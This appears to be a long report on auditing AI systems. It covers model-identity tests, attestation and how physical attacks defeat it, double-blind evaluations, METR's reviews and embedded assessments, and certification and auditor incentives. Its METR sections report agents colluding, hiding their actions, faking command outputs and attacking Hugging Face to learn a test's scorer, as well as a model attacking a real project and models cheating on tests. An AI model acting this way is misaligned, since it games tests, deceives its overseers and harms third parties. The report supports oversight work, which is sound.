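In trials with 17 models, IRIS used 80 requests to look for services that diverted 30 per cent of their traffic to a substitute model. It caught 85 per cent of them and raised false alarms in 1.7 per cent of tests of honest services. These rates cover 218 of the 272 possible pairings of an advertised model and a substitute. In the other 54, the models were often closely related, and their answers were too similar for a reliable test.

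IRIS also compared companies offering the same openly available model, and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairings because of compression and differences in the software running the model. A sensitive enough test will therefore find a difference between almost any two installations. An auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference matters, or the hospital will receive warnings about changes that don't affect its patients.

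The auditor of a proprietary model usually has no trusted copy of it, but can save a set of answers on the day of the audit and compare later answers with them. If the auditor does this weekly and accepts a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 41 per cent. An alarm should therefore lead to a second test before anyone withdraws the audit's conclusion. This method also cannot detect changes that the prompts don't test, such as the addition of an email tool.

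### Hashes, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography and special hardware can provide stronger evidence of identity, but only if the supplier cooperates.

| Method | What a valid result shows | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two files are identical | The supplier runs the file it hashed |
| Signed log | The holder of a key approved these entries | The entries were true and complete |
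| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded particular software | The chip's maker, the secrecy of its keys and the physical security of the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model produced a particular output from a particular input | Some unproven mathematical assumptions, and a link between that model and the audited one |

Hashes and signatures take very little computation. The auditor can record hashes of the model's weights and system prompt, and anyone with access to the files can later check them against those hashes. A signed log can record each change to the system. If each entry contains a hash of the previous one and the auditor keeps a copy of the latest hash, the supplier cannot rewrite old entries unnoticed. But the supplier can still leave a change out of the log, or publish the hash of one model and run another.

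Hardware attestation addresses the second problem. It relies on a trusted execution environment, also called a secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the process:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets others recognise the chip's signatures.
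2. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it.
3. The chip signs a report containing these hashes and a fresh random number from the auditor, so that nobody can present an old report as new.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. To find out what software a hash stands for, someone builds the program again from its public source code and checks that the result is identical.
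5. The report also contains a key for an encrypted connection to the enclave. A customer who uses that key knows that the answers come from the attested machine and not from another one.

The auditor has to trust the lowest layers of software, which the chip's maker keeps secret. The attested software must also prevent an administrator from logging in and changing it afterwards.

Cai and colleagues measured how much an enclave slowed a small language model on one Nvidia chip. It reduced output by about 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15 per cent with a single request. Deeper inspection causes a larger slowdown. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells such services, reports a slowdown of 33 to 38 per cent when researchers examined the internal activity of a 744-billion-parameter model inside an enclave. Most of this slowdown came from the inspection software.

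In 2025, several research teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat these protections by attaching equipment to the connection between the processor and its memory. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), one such attack, TEE.fail, extracted a key that Intel's system uses to certify its reports. Someone with that key could forge a report for software that never ran. The same paper describes a software-only attack that obtains a root secret from an older generation of AMD server chips.

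Enclave designers often don't promise to prevent physical attacks. PAL*M (2026), a scheme for attesting to properties of large AI models, is one example that excludes them. This exclusion may be reasonable for a customer who rents a computer from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers. It is a more serious gap in an audit, because an AI developer that owns its data centres has physical access to the chips used to verify its claims. The auditor could ask for machines in a building that the developer does not control, or for cameras and seals at the developer's own site.

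A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced an answer without relying on special hardware. The supplier publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. If the auditor has confirmed that the commitment matches the audited model, the supplier cannot substitute another model for any answer that comes with a valid proof. The proof covers only the calculation it describes, so a filter that alters the answer afterwards needs its own proof.

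The obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. Researchers have since developed faster methods, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial. A supplier could reduce the computation by proving only a random sample of answers, provided it has to commit to every answer before learning which ones the auditor will choose.

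### Evaluations that keep both sides' secrets

An enclave can also let the auditor test the developer's model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. The developer then cannot train on the questions, even by accident, and the auditor cannot leak the weights.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the organisations used harmless stand-ins: GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows from a biology dataset. Each side first provided a fabricated version of its material, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real material. Both sides then read and approved the code, and the enclave ran it. The process took 28 minutes on a joint call. Moving the files and running the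 test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time reaching agreement. Both sides could see the model's design, which a company would not accept for a secret model.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial protected no real secrets. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test that protected real secrets, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an American institute that studies AI auditing, each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. This time each side could also hide parts of its code. Software checked that the hidden parts used only approved functions, none of which could send data out of the enclave.

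According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud provider could break this protection only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. The physical attacks of 2025 cast doubt on that claim, and in this pilot Google owned both the model and the cloud. The evaluators therefore still relied on Google not to tamper with its own machines. The arrangement is better than sending Google readable prompts, because Google would have to mount a deliberate attack to see them.

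A private evaluation is also weak evidence about the public service unless someone shows that both use the same weights. The enclave can produce a hash of the weights it tested. If the public service ran in enclaves too and reported the same hash, outsiders would know that customers were using the tested weights.

### When an audit's conclusion should expire

Even a perfect proof of identity shows only which system ran. If version 3 of the hospital's assistant leaks records when it reads a certain letter, an attested copy of version 3 will leak them too. An unchanged system can also become less safe when its surroundings change, as the X-ray sorter did when the hospital bought a new scanner. Attackers may also invent a kind of letter that did not exist when the auditor tested the assistant.

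For these reasons, an audit's conclusion needs conditions about the system and its surroundings. The auditor of the assistant might write that the conclusion holds until 31 March 2027, as long as the weights and system prompt match the recorded hashes, the assistant has no new tools, and nobody has reported a new type of attack that works. Brundage and colleagues want a conclusion to lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions fails. Otherwise a company could keep showing customers a report that no longer describes its product.

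They propose different checks for things that change at different speeds. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a review. Automatic monitoring would cover things that can change daily, such as the settings and behaviour of a public service. For the hospital's assistant, a program could compare the hashes every hour and run an identity test every week.

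An audit has to remain valid after some small changes, or a supplier that updates its product weekly would never have a valid one. But the supplier's judgement of which changes are small is unreliable. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on programming examples, and after only 42 training steps their test could usually detect a difference in how the model continued passages from Wikipedia. The difference may have been harmless, but it shows that training for one task can affect others. After any change to the weights, the auditor should therefore repeat at least a short version of every important test, including those for tasks the supplier did not mean to change.

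A safety case makes it easier to decide what else to repeat, because it records which evidence supports which claim. If the X-ray supplier retrains its model, the safety case needs a new accuracy test, a new comparison of patient numbers and new hashes for the installed software, but the radiologists' labels for the test films remain valid. If the hospital buys another scanner instead, the hashes will still match, but the claim that new films resemble the test films needs new evidence.

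## What assessors working inside AI companies have established

Hashes and expiry dates protect an audit's conclusion only after an outside assessor has examined the system and reached one. Until 2026, outside assessors of frontier AI mostly worked remotely, sending questions to a model before its release and reading the answers. A few have since started working in developers' offices, where they can also question staff and read internal records.

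### Tests before release

Britain and the United States each announced a government institute for testing frontier AI in November 2023. A year later the two institutes jointly conducted pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then of OpenAI's o1. They measured how much the models could help with biology, cyberattacks and software development. The American institute also attacked Sonnet's safeguards, and publicly known tricks got past them in most cases. Both institutes warned that they had limited time, and neither said whether the models were safe to release.

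Britain's AI Security Institute now tracks capabilities across many models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts their success on cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert, and on simplified versions of AI research and self-replication. These charts show how fast capabilities are growing but provide little evidence of how well any developer controls its models. Testing can also cause an incident, as when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the institute's exercise. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates that incident Level 2 on a scale for loss of control over AI.

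METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, also tests models. It lists fifteen reports since March 2023. Twelve cover work done in partnership with the developer, and the other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement.

When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the test results were not misleading. METR also had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging. The checklist answers are weaker evidence than the reasoning because they are the company's own word. They still have some value, since a company that wants to mislead an assessor has to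 lie explicitly rather than stay silent.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since 2025, Anthropic has asked METR to review reports in which the company argues that the risks from its models are low. METR assesses whether the evidence supports that conclusion, much as a reviewer of a safety case would.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR acknowledged that it had assumed many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

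In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a February report by Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported this. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

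These objections show that Anthropic had not justified its conclusion, but not that the risk was high. The public saw only summaries of the survey and other internal evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold the rest.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had a much narrower basis for their later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. The veto still weakens the evidence, because readers would never learn of a review that the company had blocked.

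### METR's two risk assessments of 2026

In a review, the developer chooses the argument. METR has also carried out two assessments in which it made its own.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected that to change within months.

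METR did not need the companies' approval to publish, but each company could withdraw from the pilot without public disclosure before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

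In the second assessment, from August to October, METR studied only Anthropic, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. In length and access, this assessment was closer to the second of the four AI Assurance Levels than METR's earlier work was.

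METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale.

| Calculation | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
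|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

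METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the rate has doubled, that implies it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is broader than METR's claim about well-specified tasks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also lists METR's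 conclusion that it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating, and regrets the redactions on this point.

### The first embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found previously unknown weaknesses.

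The second was the six-day investigation at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Two of the three assessors came from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They asked which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test itself had contributed.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and its creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended. Many agents therefore looked for ways to cheat. Those that attacked Hugging Face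 seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

The assessors had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The assessors could learn little from these about agents that did something else. After they raised this and other gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search. To check the new set, the assessors picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Even if they had traced all 100, up to 3 per cent of the relevant messages could still have been missing under the rule of three.

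Reading the transcripts was harder than getting them. There were about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading full time would need about 70 years to finish. The assessors therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

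GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents. METR found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR saw no evidence that it had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

The records were also open to doubt. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had faked the output of some of their own commands, whereas auditors usually worry that the company will alter its records. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but a better fake would have been harder to find.

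### The case for embedding assessors

Charnock and colleagues argue that some risks depend so much on a company's live systems that outsiders cannot properly assess them remotely. What an AI agent can do inside a developer depends on its tasks, its permissions and who is watching it, and these change constantly. A developer could build a copy of its systems for remote assessors, but they would struggle to check that it was accurate and up to date.

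Working on site also makes it easier to follow up a surprising finding, as the extra transcripts from OpenAI show. If assessors already know the systems and have signed the necessary agreements, they can start sooner after an incident.

Security is another reason for assessors to work on site. Remote access can require a developer to send login details over the internet, whereas assessors in its offices can use the company's devices in a locked room, as European Central Bank inspectors do at banks. Access credentials can be stolen. METR's *Updates* report that attackers took one of its access keys in 2026, although the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

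Assessors on site may overhear trade secrets or discover things that embarrass the company. A court may also order them to hand over what they wrote, as happened with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. Charnock and colleagues think developers largely have to accept the risk of embarrassment, because an assessment that could not find anything embarrassing would provide no assurance.

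They recommend that assessments run continuously and cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models remain aligned with their developers' intentions throughout training and use. Assessors would have the same access as employees doing similar work, and the company would have to explain any refusal. The assessors would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company would publish its response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to its board or a similar body. The AI Evaluator Forum has also endorsed embedded assessment and, according to Charnock and colleagues, set out minimum conditions for its credibility.

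One of their suggestions would undermine the others. They say a contract could let the developer withdraw before the assessors publish their findings. That would restore much of the power of a veto, just when the developer had most reason to use it.

The evidence for these benefits comes mainly from the pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had agreed to take part. Charnock and colleagues also point to nuclear power, banking and meat production, where inspectors work on site. Inspectors in those industries have legal powers that METR lacks.

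### Pledges and progress

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded assessors. Under the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the assessors are to check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

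Anthropic has made the more visible progress. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. But not all of this work resulted from Amodei's pledge, because METR's eleven-week assessment had started a month earlier.

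One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. Their report, published on 22 October, described new weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues describe only Amodei's commitment as an ongoing arrangement.

### Capture and redaction

Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors among employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo similarly said that auditors who have a desk and a badge and go to staff drinks on Fridays make friends with employees, and then find it hard to criticise them.

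Gyges adds that METR's staff already have close ties to the industry. METR has acknowledged that some staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although it accepts free access and computing credit. It says it relies on donations and discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it does not need a developer's money to survive. It has also published findings that Anthropic would not have welcomed, including a critical review in May.

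But METR does need the companies' cooperation. It has acknowledged that its assessors at OpenAI worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This worry influenced some of their decisions in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Their experience is direct evidence of the pressure that Edwards and Chiodo describe, and the pressure arose after only six days on site.

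Amodei cites banking as a precedent because supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that supervisors had deferred too much to banks. Rules can reduce this deference. For example, some senior American bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it, and Charnock and colleagues suggest similar limits for AI assessors. Chiodo's advice makes deference harder to avoid, however, because he wants auditors to learn mainly from talking to staff.

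The other main dispute is about redaction. Amodei reserved the right to remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves such a right at the start has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

Companies have had different rights in each engagement:

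| Engagement | Company's rights over publication | Material removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight review of Anthropic's August report | Veto the review or redact any part | None |
| Four-company assessment | Redact or anonymise private information, or leave silently | Some details that supported the main claims |
| Investigation at OpenAI | Redact private information | Some figures and background on the main model; all but 30 of more than 100 direct excerpts from agents' reasoning, some of which METR paraphrased |
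| Eleven-week assessment at Anthropic | Redact private information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings under the new arrangement. METR may disclose that material was redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. These terms are clearly better than a veto, and METR used them in November to warn readers how much evidence was missing.

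They do not fully answer Edwards. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible reason to protect details of AI research, but the same details could show whether METR's estimate was right. Readers cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish. A second assessor with access to the unredacted report could check METR's reasoning and the need for each redaction without making anything public.

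### Confirmed claims, corrected claims and remaining gaps

METR's second review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is the clearest example of an assessor both confirming and correcting a company's claims. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. Its agreement adds real support because it had seen the private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. But METR also thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

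METR's access also exposed a difference between two versions of the report that testing through a public interface could not have revealed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers little idea of how close the figure was to 2.

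At OpenAI, the assessors confirmed that agents had worked together and tried to conceal their actions. The agreed scope excluded how this behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis, but the assessors did not see the company's report before publication or check its claims.

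None of these engagements would reliably have exposed a company that set out to deceive its assessors. At OpenAI, the assessors could request data but could not take it from the company's systems themselves. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the assessors saw no sign of redaction, but they had no independent copy to check them against. They also could not test whether the main model would have done something worse in other circumstances, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

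## Certificates, and who checks and pays the auditor

A hospital choosing a record-summarising assistant will probably see a certificate, a page or two in which an outside body states that the supplier meets a standard, because it cannot send its own assessors to the supplier's offices for eleven weeks. The certificate's value depends on what the certifier examined and whether it could afford to refuse to issue it.

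### The chain behind a certificate

Conformity assessment is the general name for showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. In January 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that its AI management system had gained certification under the standard ISO/IEC 42001. A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation runs part of its work. Several bodies had a part in that certificate:

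| Link in the chain | In Anthropic's case | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an AI management system |
| Assessors | Schellman's audit team | An examination of the company against the standard |
| Certifier | Schellman Compliance | The decision to issue, refuse or withdraw the certificate |
| Accreditation body | ANSI National Accreditation Board | A check that the certifier is competent and impartial |
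| Mutual recognition | International Accreditation Forum | An agreement among accreditation bodies to accept one another's work |

Because of the last link, a company does not need a separate certificate for each country. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, says that Schellman's certificates are valid in every country with a member of the forum.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to every body that certifies management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*. ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025, after Amazon and Anthropic had obtained their certificates.

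India's accreditation body, NABCB, sets out the requirements of both standards in a checklist for certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certifier audits a new client in two stages, returns at least once a year, and repeats the full assessment in the third year. It may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits.

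Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier thinks it cannot do an adequate audit without that material, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. Otherwise the audit can go ahead, so a company can obtain a certificate without showing the auditors its source code.

### Certifying a company and certifying a product

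Bodies that certify products, processes and services follow a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. Under it, a certifier could send version 3 of the hospital's assistant to a laboratory for testing and then issue a certificate for that version. The certifier would need a product standard that sets limits to test against, and ISO/IEC 25059 does not set any.

An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 would instead ask whether the company had recognised the risk of leaks, put someone in charge of it and followed its own procedures. A company could do all of that and still sell an assistant that leaks records.

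One advantage of certifying the management system is that a company's way of testing updates usually changes more slowly than the product. A product certificate may become outdated with the next update. A hospital that expects twenty updates a year would benefit from evidence that the supplier tests every update properly, but it would still need the results of those tests.

### What one certificate covers

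Automation Anywhere, a Californian company, sells software, including AI agents, that automates office work. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) confirms that the company's AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers all the company's AI-based automation products, the cloud services it hosts them on, and the staff who build and support them.

| On the certificate | What a customer may infer | What remains unknown |
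|---|---|---|
| The management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 | In October 2025, the company's procedures for managing AI satisfied an outside auditor | How often any product makes a mistake |
| The scope includes the company's own models and others supplied through Microsoft, Google and Amazon | The procedures apply to products that use these models | How the outside developers trained and tested their models |
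| A "statement of applicability", version 1.2 of June 2025 | The company has listed which of the standard's controls it applies | Which controls those are, unless the customer obtains the list |
| Expiry on 21 October 2028 | A-LIGN will monitor the company until then | Whether the models of 2028 will resemble those of 2025 |

The certificate does not specify any model versions, so Automation Anywhere could replace every model it uses without making the certificate false. A-LIGN also states that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products are certified. A management-system audit is not a legal compliance audit, as NABCB's checklist notes, so a certificate does not show that a company obeys the law, including the EU AI Act.

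The scope of audits varies between companies. AWS obtained its certificate for four named services and passed its first yearly check in November 2025 with no findings. Microsoft's audits cover Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a list of its outside audits, shows that scope can also differ between a company's own products. For OpenAI's business products, the list includes security and privacy audits but not ISO/IEC 42001. This omission does not mean that OpenAI manages AI worse than its competitors.

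Companies' announcements are easier to misread than the certificates. Anthropic said the key elements of its certified framework included "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". A hurried reader might conclude that Schellman had verified how Claude behaves. Eighteen months later, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. The certificate did not cover what went wrong, so the attack does not disprove it. The same is true of the Windows 2000 certificate and the Blaster worm.

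### The auditor's customer

The company that wants a certificate usually chooses the certifier and pays its fee, and can choose another next time if it dislikes the result. Certifiers therefore need to keep the companies they audit happy. Schellman advertises its client-satisfaction scores and client retention on the same page as its directory of certificates. This is normal for a firm that sells services and does not show that its auditors are lenient.

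Companies can hire consultants to help them pass. One, E Com Security Solutions, advertises that every client it has guided through ISO/IEC 42001 passed at the first attempt, typically within two weeks. It may prepare its clients well, but if companies that manage AI badly passed as easily as those that manage it well, a certificate would not help tell them apart.

The rules for certifiers forbid them to let commercial pressure affect their impartiality. They do not remove the pressure.

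### The Gujarat trial

To find out whether such pressure changes what auditors report, researchers need a separate source of accurate readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) obtained one in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

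The system had strict safeguards on paper. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

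The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other half, picked at random, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
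4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors they might do this. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

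Under the new system, this share was 23 percentage points lower, or about 80 per cent. About six months after the last audits, the plants under that system polluted on average 0.21 standard deviations less than the other plants, and the dirtiest among them had made the largest reductions.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme. But some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system still reported 39 per cent of their particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14 per cent there.

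Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, which they argue reinforce one another. Auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose them, even with rechecks, and a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the readings.

They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. In AI, the closest match to a pollution reading is a claim that a second auditor can retest, such as how often the hospital's assistant leaks records. Many conclusions about frontier AI depend more on judgement. METR's estimate of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research was one of these, so an honest second assessor might have reached a different figure. In such cases, paying assessors to agree could reward conformity instead of accuracy.

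The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that used its powers. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. An AI company that loses a voluntary certificate may lose only some customers. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how much the same changes would improve AI audits, though it is good evidence that rules on paper do not keep auditors honest when the companies they audit choose and pay them.

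### When the wrong companies seek certificates

Lenient certification can also attract the wrong applicants, a problem economists call adverse selection. As in Akerlof's market for second-hand cars, buyers cannot judge quality, so the worst sellers have the most to gain when all sellers are treated alike.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 websites are dishonest. Dishonest sites need a way to reassure visitors, so they may be more likely than honest ones to apply for a seal of approval. If 20 per cent of the dishonest sites and 10 per cent of the honest ones apply, the certifier receives 20 dishonest applicants and 90 honest ones. If it accepts them all, 18 per cent of the certified sites are dishonest, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. For certified sites to be more likely to be honest than uncertified ones, the certifier would have to reject more than half of the dishonest applicants without rejecting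 any honest ones.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found this pattern among real websites. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that companies such as Microsoft and eBay displayed. Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave websites single-use email addresses to see how much junk mail followed, and installed their downloads to look for spyware.

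| Popular websites | Number rated | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

The gap between sites with and without the TRUSTe seal remained when Edelman controlled for site popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. He attributed the gap to weak checking. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. BBBOnLine, a rival, examined applicants more closely. Its result looks better, with three failures in 287 sites, but the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.7 per cent, so its members may have been no safer than other sites.

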